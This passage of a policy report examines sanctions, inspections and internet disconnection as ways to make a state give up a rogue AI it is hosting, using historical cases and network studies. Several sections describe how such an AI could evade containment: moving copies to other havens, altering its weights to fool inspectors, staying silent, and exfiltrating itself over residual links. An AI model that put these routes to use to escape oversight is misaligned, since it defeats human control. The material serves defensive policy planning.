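Jentleson and Whytock attribute Libya's interest in a deal partly to the needs of its oil industry, which relied heavily on American technology. Separate American sanctions had cut off the supply of parts, and in 1999 the head of the national oil company said his staff had been searching junkyards for parts to repair. Officials who wanted foreign investment had been arguing with hardliners since the mid-1990s, and in 1998 Qaddafi sided with them.

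Jentleson and Whytock conclude that pressure works best when the demand is limited, concessions bring rewards and the threat is credible. It also helps if influential people in the target country would gain from a deal. American air strikes on Libya in 1986 made the threat of force credible, but the United States also wanted to overthrow Qaddafi, so he had little reason to make concessions. The strikes strengthened him against his rivals.

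The sanctions probably gave Libya a reason to bargain, and the new terms made an agreement possible. Had the United States and Britain kept insisting on a trial in one of their own courts, the sanctions might have collapsed with both suspects still in Libya.

### Why did the Taliban refuse?

The United States imposed sanctions on the Taliban in July 1999. In October the Security Council adopted Resolution 1267, demanding that they surrender bin Laden, whom an American court had indicted over the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa. The resolution also banned Taliban flights abroad and froze their funds, and Resolution 1333 added an arms embargo in December 2000. Bin Laden was still in Afghanistan when the United States attacked in October 2001.

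American officials pressed the Taliban to expel Osama bin Laden more than 30 times, according to the National Security Archive's *Taliban File Update* (2005), which draws on declassified documents. A year before the September 2001 attacks, an American diplomat promised that the sanctions would end if the Taliban expelled him, OODA Loop (2005) reports. The US ambassador to Pakistan also told a senior Taliban official that the United States was not trying to destroy the Taliban.

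Like Libya, the Taliban therefore faced a specific demand and were offered a reward and an assurance about their own survival. But they had much less to lose from sanctions. Only three governments recognised them, and years of war had already ruined the economy. They had no oil industry in need of American parts and few businessmen who could press their leader, Mullah Omar, to make a deal. Few Afghans could have afforded to fly abroad even without a flight ban. Bin Laden, meanwhile, supplied the Taliban with money and fighters.

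Pakistan was one of the Taliban's few allies, but American pressure through Pakistan had little effect, according to UPI (2004). Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, told American officials he had limited influence, and he failed to persuade Mullah Omar at a meeting in April 2000 (Dawn). The Taliban came closer to changing their minds in the autumn of 1998, after American cruise missiles hit training camps in Afghanistan. The United States then received intelligence that Taliban leaders were arguing over whether bin Laden could stay (Dawn).

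The Taliban also claimed that the evidence against him was insufficient, and a government accused of hosting a rogue AI could say the same.

### Sudan and Serbia

In June 1995 gunmen tried to kill Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, in Ethiopia. The Security Council demanded that Sudan extradite three suspects, and in April 1996 it ordered states to reduce Sudan's diplomatic staff and restrict its officials' travel. Sudan said it could not find the men and never surrendered them. The UN demand did not cover Osama bin Laden, who had lived in Sudan since the early 1990s, but the United States wanted Sudan to expel him. He left for Afghanistan in May 1996.

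Bin Laden's departure from Sudan was the fastest result of the four, and probably the worst. Sudan improved its standing with the United States a little, while bin Laden moved to a country where foreign governments had even less influence. Governments that ask a host only to get rid of a rogue AI could make the same mistake, because the AI might move its copies to another haven before the host shut down its servers.

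Serbia surrendered its former leader, Slobodan Milošević, in return for aid. He lost power in October 2000, more than a year after the tribunal in The Hague had indicted him. The US Congress had made some aid after 31 March 2001 conditional on cooperation with the tribunal, and Serbian police arrested him on 1 April. The Serbian government sent him to The Hague on 28 June, one day before a conference at which foreign donors pledged about $1.3 billion.

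The dates strongly suggest the money mattered. But Serbia's new leaders had defeated Milošević and had little reason to protect him. A similar offer might persuade a new government to remove an AI its predecessor had sheltered, but it would be less likely to persuade an intelligence service that was still using the AI.

### How often do sanctions work?

In the best-known count, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott reviewed 115 uses of sanctions between 1914 and 1990 and judged 40 of them, about a third, successful. Pape (1997) re-examined those 40 cases in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* and accepted only five as successes, about 4 per cent of the 115.

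Hufbauer and colleagues differ from Pape mainly over how much credit sanctions deserve. Hufbauer and colleagues scored each case from 1 to 4 for the result and from 1 to 4 for how much sanctions had contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted nine or more as a success, so a "modest contribution" (3) to a fairly good result (3) was enough. Pape counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demands after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and if nothing else explained the concession better.

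Pape thought force had decided the outcome in 18 of the 40 cases. For example, Hufbauer and colleagues counted the end of white rule in Rhodesia as a success for sanctions, but Pape credited the guerrilla war. He found no meaningful concession in another eight cases, did not consider six to be economic sanctions, and judged three unclear. Elliott challenged his recount, but he defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

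A government trying to remove a rogue AI would probably combine sanctions with diplomacy and other threats, so it would want to know whether sanctions help. Hufbauer and colleagues come closer to answering that question. But some of the cases they count as successes are hard to defend, such as the League of Nations' pressure on Greece in 1925, when the League had rejected sanctions in favour of a show of naval force.

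CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) reported an academic consensus that sanctions achieve "some meaningful behavioral change", a looser standard than Pape's, in about 40 per cent of cases. Figures in Cato Unbound, an online journal, show success rates of 27 per cent against autocracies and 18 per cent where relations were already hostile. Russia, Iran and North Korea are all autocracies with hostile relations with the United States. Successful sanctions took an average of 4.4 years.

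None of these rates measures how often states surrender people. They may also miss some of the easiest successes, because a host that gives in to a private threat may never appear in the records.

### Sanctions on Russian hosting companies

Governments can also sanction the companies that rent servers to criminals. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian bulletproof host that ransomware criminals used. The United States sanctioned Aeza in July. In November all three governments sanctioned Media Land, three of its leaders and three related businesses, according to the Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025).

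Such sanctions freeze a company's assets in the countries that impose them and forbid people there to deal with it, but they do not shut down its servers in Russia. According to *Media Land Sanctioned*, a blog post by the security company Gridinsoft, Aeza's leaders created a British company called Hypercore after the July sanctions, set up front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan, and appointed a new director. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore in November, more than four months after the first American sanctions on Aeza.

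The National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) predicted that the Media Land sanctions would make it harder for criminals to plan attacks and profit from them. The prediction may be right, but there is no public count of the customers Media Land lost or the attacks that stopped. The Australian Federal Police (2025) said that two men behind the company had provided services to cybercriminals over ten years, so they had plenty of time to gain customers before the sanctions.

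Zservers suffered a more obvious loss because some of its servers were in Amsterdam. Within days of the February sanctions, Dutch police took 127 of them offline.

Sanctioning a rogue AI directly could be legally difficult. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. An American appeals court ruled in 2024 that the sanctions could not cover the service's unchangeable programs, because the law applied to property and nobody owned them. The Treasury withdrew the sanctions in 2025. An AI that nobody owned might raise a similar problem, but sanctions could still target the owners of its servers, its human helpers and the exchanges that handled its money.

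### What would it mean to surrender an AI?

Handing over a copy of an AI's weights would not stop the original. A demand to surrender the AI would therefore have to require the host to stop every copy on its territory, delete the stored weights and memory, turn over any money and passwords it found, and prevent the AI from coming back.

The Lockerbie demands show that some promises are easier to check than others. The Secretary-General could report that two men had landed in the Netherlands, but it was harder to establish whether Libya had given up terrorism. In 1999 a group of states argued that Libya had already met every requirement (United Nations, 1999). The Council did not lift the sanctions permanently until September 2003, after Libya had accepted responsibility for the bombing and agreed to pay $2.7 billion in compensation.

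Chips are easier to count than copies of an AI. Inspectors at the 10-megawatt site described earlier could check the serial numbers on its 6,160 chips, remove the chips and confirm that the building no longer used much electricity. But if the host hid 16 chips, about a quarter of one per cent, it could keep one copy of the largest model running. It could also hide the weights on an ordinary disk.

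### Who could check?

No international body is responsible for confirming that a state has removed a rogue AI. The closest precedent in the Libyan case is the inspection of Libya's secret weapons programmes. In October 2003 the United States and its allies intercepted a ship carrying nuclear equipment to Libya. Libya then let American and British experts inspect its laboratories and factories, and they found more nuclear activity than they had expected, according to Jentleson and Whytock. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, also helped check the programme.

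Inspectors looking for an AI would need similar access to data centres, and preferably intelligence from sources other than the host. The model's developer could help them recognise its weights. But the host could alter the weights slightly, so that the file no longer matched the original while the AI still worked much as before.

The host might also fear what the inspectors would learn. Annan's promise that nobody would question the Libyan suspects about unrelated matters protected Libya's other secrets. A government that had used an AI to steal from its rivals would want a similar promise, or to erase the AI's memory before anyone examined it. Erasing it might make the deal possible, but would destroy evidence of other copies and of the people who had helped the AI.

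Investigators could instead wait to see if the attacks stopped. Suppose they thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the host had kept a copy of the AI, and that a hidden copy had a 10 per cent chance of revealing itself each week. After 20 quiet weeks, they would put the chance that a copy remained at about 11 per cent. But if the copy stayed silent, or the host switched it off until the sanctions ended, investigators would learn almost nothing from 20 quiet weeks.

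Other states could suspend sanctions in stages as the host let inspectors in, gave up chips and went without a new incident. But the host would need to trust that the relief would continue even if copies of the AI in other countries kept attacking.

### Is seven years too long?

Seven years is far too long to wait for the removal of an AI that is already multiplying in other countries, and even the nine months Serbia took might be too long.

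Sanctions that take years to work could still help if other countries were removing copies faster than the copies multiplied. But the haven in the earlier example, which sends out 100 copies a day, would send out about 256,000 over seven years, and those countries would have to keep finding and removing them the whole time.

The AI and its hardware would probably also change in that time. If the amount of new computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, it would be about 650 times as large after seven years. A model that needed a government's help at the start might by then run cheaply on ordinary equipment. The government might also have copied the model or come to depend on its work, and so be less willing to give it up.

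Sanctions would probably work better if threatened before a government agreed to host an AI, because it would not yet have invested in the AI and could comply without admitting that it had sheltered one. If the AI was already there, other states could offer the host a quick benefit for shutting down a known site, then negotiate over inspections. Serbia's donors set their deadlines months ahead, but an AI could copy itself within hours, so states would need to prepare the offer in advance.

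### What if the host has a veto?

The Security Council was able to impose sanctions on Libya because none of its five permanent members vetoed them. China abstained on both sanctions resolutions. The second passed by 11 votes to none, with four abstentions, according to the U.S. Department of State.

If Russia or China were the host, it could veto UN sanctions on itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes, but not from votes on binding sanctions. Either country could also use its veto to protect an ally, as Russia did when it vetoed the resolution on the UN's North Korea panel. The United States and its partners could still impose their own sanctions, as they did against the hosting companies, but the host state could keep trading with other countries.

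The veto also makes it risky to suspend sanctions early. The Washington Institute, a think tank that studies the Middle East, noted that the Council would have needed a new resolution to reimpose the suspended measures on Libya. A state hosting a rogue AI could therefore shut down a few servers, win a suspension and start them again, and an ally with a permanent seat on the Council could veto renewed sanctions.

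The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a way around this. If a party to the agreement complained that Iran had broken it, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and none could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. A similar clause could make it safer to suspend sanctions on a state hosting a rogue AI, but Russia and China would have to accept it beforehand, probably while they still expected the host to be another country.

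## Can a non-cooperating country be cut off from the internet?

The foreign companies that carry a country's internet traffic can stop doing so even if the country is a permanent member of the Security Council and vetoes UN sanctions on itself. If enough of them withdrew, a rogue AI in that country would find it much harder to attack foreign computers, earn money from foreign customers or send copies of itself abroad. A handful of companies could probably isolate North Korea, which has very few links to the outside world. A complete cut is unlikely for Russia or China because they have many more links.

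Nobody has publicly documented a government disconnecting another country because of an AI, so the evidence comes from other cases: Ukraine's 2022 attempt to have Russia disconnected, outages in North Korea, and the shutdowns Iran's government imposed on its own people in 2026.

### How a country connects to the rest of the internet

The internet consists of many thousands of networks, which companies, universities and governments run separately. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver data to, and the neighbours pass the information on. If a network withdraws its announcement and no other network offers a path, other networks no longer have a route to those addresses.

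Most networks pay a larger network to carry their traffic to the rest of the internet, a service called transit. Networks also swap traffic directly at exchange points, where they connect to the same equipment. Data crosses borders by cable or satellite. The domain name system (DNS) separately translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses.

| Part | Who controls it | What its withdrawal would do |
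|---|---|---|
| Route announcements | Each network announces its own addresses, and its neighbours choose whether to accept them | Make the addresses unreachable if every neighbour refuses them |
| Transit | Large carriers, many of them private | Push traffic onto other carriers, or cut off a country that has none left |
| Exchange points | Local companies and associations | Send traffic by longer or more expensive routes |
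| Cables | Telecom and technology companies, under permits from the countries where the cables land | Reduce capacity, severely in places with few cables |
| Satellites | The operator and the governments that regulate it | Disconnect satellite users only |
| Domain names | ICANN coordinates the top level, and 12 organisations run the root servers | Break names, but not connections that use numerical addresses |

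A government may be able to cut its own country off from the internet even when foreign governments cannot. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (2026), by Doug Madory of the network-monitoring company Kentik, explains that Iranian operators reach the outside world through two gateways, a dominant one run by the state's Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) and a smaller academic one. Iran's government can therefore disconnect nearly everyone by giving orders to two organisations. But TIC has several foreign transit providers, including Russia's state-owned Rostelecom. Other governments would have to persuade all of them to cut TIC off, and Rostelecom might well refuse.

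### Ukraine's requests to disconnect Russia

Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names worldwide. According to ICANN's reply, Marby (2022), he asked it to revoke Russia's national domains, such as .ru, and to arrange for the certificates that prove Russian websites are genuine to be cancelled. He also asked it to shut down the root servers in Russia, which belong to the top level of the domain name system (DNS).

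On 2 March, ICANN refused Ukraine's request to cut Russia off from the internet. Its president, Göran Marby, wrote that ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions and acted to keep the workings of the internet out of politics (Digital Watch, *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off*). He also argued that nobody could do what Ukraine wanted, since "no one actor has the ability to control [the internet] or shut it down" (The Independent, *Russia to remain on internet as authorities refuse Ukraine's demand*).

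Ukraine also asked RIPE NCC, which registers internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, to withdraw Russian networks' right to use their addresses. RIPE NCC's board had just resolved that political disputes and war should not affect people's means of communicating, including the correct registration of addresses (Kaufmann, 2022). In its reply of 10 March, RIPE NCC (2022) condemned the violence against Ukraine but left the Russian registrations in place.

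If both organisations had agreed, ordinary Russians would have been affected more than a rogue AI. Many websites and email addresses would have stopped working without .ru, but the cables and routes would have kept working. A program can reach a server by its numerical address without using its name, and an AI could register a .com name anyway. Russian networks could also have kept announcing their addresses after the registrations were cancelled, so cutting them off would have required other networks to reject those announcements.

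### What happened when two carriers left Russia

In March 2022 two large American transit providers, Cogent and Lumen, said they would stop serving Russia. *The Effect of the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict from the Perspective of Internet eXchanges* (2022) found that Russia's network had not suffered much damage. The number of address blocks that Russian networks announced went up. The London exchange LINX had announced measures against customers linked to the Russian government, but the study did not find the expected drop in Russian connections there. It attributes Russia's resilience to the many other transit providers available.

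Counting address blocks is a crude test, because a network can announce more of them without gaining capacity. *Internet Performance in the 2022 Conflict in Ukraine* (Mizrahi, 2022) instead uses several public sources of performance data. In the first two months of the war, performance improved in Russia and got much worse in Ukraine. Some of the improvement may have come from lighter use, since Netflix had left Russia and the government had blocked Facebook and Twitter.

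According to a CNN report cited in the study of exchanges, the carriers wanted to limit Russia's ability to carry out cyberattacks, not to disconnect the country. If every Western carrier had left together, Russian users would probably have noticed. But Chinese and Central Asian carriers could have kept some traffic moving, and each would have had more incentive to stay as others left, because customers with fewer alternatives pay more.

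A partial cut would do little to contain an AI. Suppose a country has 10 terabits per second of international capacity and loses 99 per cent of it. The remaining 100 gigabits per second could carry the 600-gigabyte model described earlier out of the country in 48 seconds. The AI could also attack its victims through a third country. An agent in Russia that could reach one rented server in China could use it to attack an American company. To prevent that, the United States would have to persuade China to filter the traffic, or cut off China as well.

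### North Korea's outages

North Korea's internet connection failed for more than nine hours on 22 December 2014. Three days earlier, President Obama had promised to respond to the hacking of Sony Pictures, which the United States blamed on North Korea. North Korea blamed the United States for the outage, but nobody has publicly proved what caused it. At the time, the country had about a thousand internet addresses, and its only route out was through a Chinese carrier, China Unicom. A Russian carrier, TransTeleCom, added a second route in 2017.

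In January 2022 North Korea went offline several times. An American security researcher, Alejandro Caceres, later said he had caused the outages from his home by overloading North Korean servers and routers. North Korean hackers had targeted him the year before, and he was angry that his government had done little about it. If his account is right, one skilled person can take a very small national network offline for a few hours.

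Neither episode stopped North Korea's cybercrime, partly because many of its workers are abroad and use foreign connections. Attacks like Caceres's also stop working when the attacker gives up or the defenders repair their equipment. A lasting cut would need the cooperation of only two companies, the Chinese and Russian carriers, but both are in countries with reasons to refuse.

Who controls a country's internet links matters more than how many it has. Thailand could cut the internet supply to Myanmar's scam compounds because the lines came from Thailand, and even then the compounds switched to satellite internet. A country with hundreds of links is likely to have at least one supplier that no coalition could force to disconnect it, but whether a country with only two can be cut off depends on its neighbours' politics.

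### What still got through in Iran?

Iran's government shut down the internet twice in 2026. The first shutdown began on 8 January, during mass protests, and lasted about two and a half weeks. The second followed American and Israeli air strikes on 28 February and lasted until 26 May. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) dates the start of the second shutdown to 1 March and calls it the longest documented shutdown in the country.

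Iran looked almost normal to foreign routing equipment throughout. TIC withdrew its routes for the newer type of internet address, IPv6, which usually accounted for less than 1 per cent of traffic. It kept announcing most of its ordinary routes, so foreign networks went on sending data to Iran, and the gateway discarded it. In 2019, by contrast, the share of Iran's address blocks visible abroad fell from 85 to 55 per cent. Kentik points out that Egypt went further in January 2011 and made itself completely unreachable by withdrawing its routes.

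Keeping the routes let the government choose who stayed online. On 9 January, traffic from Iran was less than 0.01 per cent of its earlier peak, according to Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown*. In the second shutdown the government let much more traffic through. *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) describes "white SIM cards" that gave officials, state media figures and allies of the regime unfiltered access. Phone companies also began selling "Pro Internet" SIM cards to a limited group. A government spokesperson said in March that access was for people who could spread the government's message.

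Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka also counted the machines that foreign scanners could still reach. The lowest sustained count was 10,000 to 11,000, about 1 per cent of the usual 935,000. Many of these machines belonged to the mobile network's core systems, the state's backbone network, hosting companies and TIC itself. Others had never been behind the gateway. ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, seemed to have stayed online, but about 98 per cent of the observed routes to it led through foreign networks. The video company SabaIdea had 5 of its 15 address blocks on a British-based network that TIC could not block without affecting that network's other customers. An AI that put some of its services on foreign networks could keep them running while its host country was offline, although it would need some link to control them from there.

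Outsiders could easily misjudge whether such a cut was working. After each shutdown, scanners seemed to find about 3.6 times as many Iranian machines as before, because a device at the gateway was sending false replies that appeared to come from some 3 million machines that did not exist. A government trying to confirm that it had isolated an AI would need several kinds of measurement and might still miss a private link.

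Satellites offered another connection to the outside. Starlink has worked in Iran without a licence since 2022, using terminals that activists smuggle in. Iran complained to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. One of the agency's boards urged Norway, which shares responsibility with the United States for registering Starlink, to have the unauthorised service disabled. The board could not enforce this, and Starlink kept operating, though Iran jammed it in some cities and passed a law allowing the death penalty for using it.

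Iran's shutdown was unusually easy because the government controlled the gateways and wanted the cut. A coalition outside the country would have neither control of the gateways nor the government's cooperation. A government protecting an AI could also put it on the same list of approved users as its officials, and let everyone else compete for the remaining capacity.

### Could the United States shut down the whole internet?

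Shutting down the internet worldwide would avoid the problem of isolating one host country, but do enormous harm. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers this and two other extreme measures against an AI that threatens an imminent catastrophe and has spread around the world or is about to. The United States might be able to carry out these measures quickly and alone, but Vermeer finds none of the three reliable. One of the other two is exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, which could require 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong electromagnetic pulse. The other is releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or use up its computing resources.

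He describes three ways to attempt an internet shutdown:

- **Withdrawing routes.** The United States would need control of nearly all the "Tier 1" networks, the largest carriers, which reach the whole internet without paying anyone for transit. Most are probably based abroad. A capable AI might also find new routes through smaller networks.
- **Disabling the DNS.** This looks easier, because nine of the 12 organisations that run the root servers have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Other servers keep copies of the root records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could carry on using numerical addresses.
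- **Physically disconnecting cables and exchange points.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it, and organise this without the internet.

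Vermeer excludes local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting the power to a data centre, so his pessimism does not directly apply to a single haven. In some ways a haven is an easier target, because only the links across its borders matter and investigators elsewhere could keep using the internet to look for other copies of the AI. But the government protecting the AI could reopen links as fast as others closed them, whereas a global shutdown would not depend on that government's cooperation.

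### Disconnection as one step in a response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats disconnection as one part of a wider plan for catastrophic AI incidents and sorts responses into three classes by severity. Class 0 affects at most a single data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down groups of AI servers and dividing networks into parts that cannot reach each other. Class 2 shuts down essential services such as electricity and would probably harm billions of people.

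He would use network segmentation in two ways. Against an AI that is deliberately resisting control, officials would approve it as one step in a series of increasingly severe measures and keep it in place until they verified that the threat was gone. For accidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, he proposes national "circuit breakers" that would work automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse.

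Other countries can't make a haven install circuit breakers in its network, but the haven's neighbours could install them on their own side of the border. These would automatically stop traffic from the haven when, for example, several power companies reported attacks from there. This would be much faster than negotiating with every carrier during a crisis. However, false alarms could trigger the breakers, and an attacker who could imitate traffic from a rival country might get that country disconnected.

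The step after containment is what Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation. Authorities must remove the AI before they reconnect anything, or it will no longer be contained. In a haven, only the host can do this, so foreign governments would have to keep the country disconnected for as long as the host refused. Gruetzemacher describes indefinite containment as the only certain method, but thinks governments are unlikely to choose it. He leaves aside the geopolitics, noting only that a global response would require either coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty.

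### What would isolation do to the agents?

The agents would keep running, because their chips, electricity and weights would still be inside the country, and a domestic network like Iran's would let them communicate with each other. How much they could do abroad would depend on the connection that remained. The table assumes that an instruction is 2,000 characters long and that an agent working on foreign websites loads one two-megabyte page a minute.

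| Connection left | Instructions sent per second | Agents that could work on foreign websites | Time to send a 600 GB model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 megabit per second | About 60 | 3 | 56 days |
| 100 megabits per second | About 6,000 | 375 | 13 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | About 600,000 | 37,500 | 8 minutes |

Even the slowest of these connections could direct many copies running abroad. Isolation would do more to limit agents that work on foreign systems from inside the haven. The 3,850 agents on the 10-megawatt site described earlier would need about 1 gigabit per second in total, so a single satellite connection of 100 megabits per second would leave about nine-tenths of them without enough capacity. Isolation would also slow the transfer of new copies to other countries, where a shrinking population of copies might depend on them, though somebody could carry the weights over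 the border on a disk.

Even a brief reconnection could undo much of the effect of cutting a country off. In November 2008, two carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled several large botnets, and the world's spam fell by more than half. A few days later, McColo briefly reconnected through a backup arrangement with a Swedish carrier. The operators of one botnet used that time to redirect their infected computers to new control servers in Russia.

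The agents would probably lose much of their income, because they couldn't do paid work for foreign clients or easily rob foreign companies. Spending money they already had would be easier, since a bitcoin payment takes only a few hundred bytes. Trading on Iranian cryptocurrency exchanges fell by about 80 per cent between 27 February and 1 March, according to the tracing company TRM Labs (cited in Analytics Insight's *Iran Crypto Activity Plunges 80% Following US-Israel Strikes and Internet Shutdowns*, 2026). But bitcoin activity in the country, a different measure, rose from about 20 per cent of normal to more than 75 per cent by the end of the shutdown, while general internet traffic stayed below 1 per cent (EconoTimes, 2026). The data do not show who made the transactions. They could have come from a few privileged users, but an AI with government protection would be among those users.

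Agents that could no longer reach foreign targets would be more likely to take money or chips from their host country, which might persuade its government to remove them. A government that controlled the agents' hardware could instead use them against its own dissidents.

### Harm to residents and the case for national internets

Iran's shutdowns cut off about 90 million people. In January the government also blocked international phone calls, and parts of the domestic network failed. Iran's communications minister acknowledged that about 10 million people depended on the digital economy. Much of what happened during the protests and the war did not reach the outside world at the time, according to ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access* (2026). A foreign coalition that isolated a haven would help its government hide similar events. It would also cut off people who might want to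 help the coalition, such as a data-centre engineer who had noticed a rogue AI on his servers.

The damage continues after the connection returns. On 26 May, Iranian traffic reached only 40 per cent of its highest level that year, according to Cloudflare's *Iran Internet partially restored May 2026* (2026). Two days later it was about 60 per cent of its level before the January shutdown (Filterwatch, 2026). In October, VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%* (2026) reported that a limited group had unrestricted access but most Iranians still did not.

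Officials in a haven would suffer least from isolation, so it would put less pressure on them. They might also retaliate. VOA reports that a senior officer in Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the internet cables under the Strait of Hormuz if anyone attacked Iranian infrastructure. Those cables carry less than 1 per cent of the world's international capacity, but damage to them would disrupt communications in neighbouring countries uninvolved in the dispute.

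Over time, isolating one country could encourage others to prepare for the same treatment. Andrew Sullivan, then head of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, called the demands to disconnect Russia a "slippery slope" towards a "Splinternet" of separate national networks (Tech Newsday, 2022). Iran was already building its national network in 2012, ostensibly so that the country could keep working if others cut it off. Actually cutting a country off would strengthen the case for such networks. Madory notes that a domestic network makes shutdowns less damaging for the government that orders them. It would also make a foreign cutoff less damaging, so the threat would weaken each time it was carried out.

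Some governments are already building national networks, mainly to control their own citizens, and would continue even if other countries refrained from disconnecting anyone. The objection is stronger for countries that have not yet decided whether to build one. They might more easily accept a narrower measure, such as an agreement among carriers to refuse traffic from the addresses of a single data centre hosting an AI. The host country could move the AI to other addresses or hide its traffic among that of hospitals and banks, so the carriers would have to keep updating the list. But most residents would stay online, and the host country would have to disrupt its own networks each time it helped the AI move.
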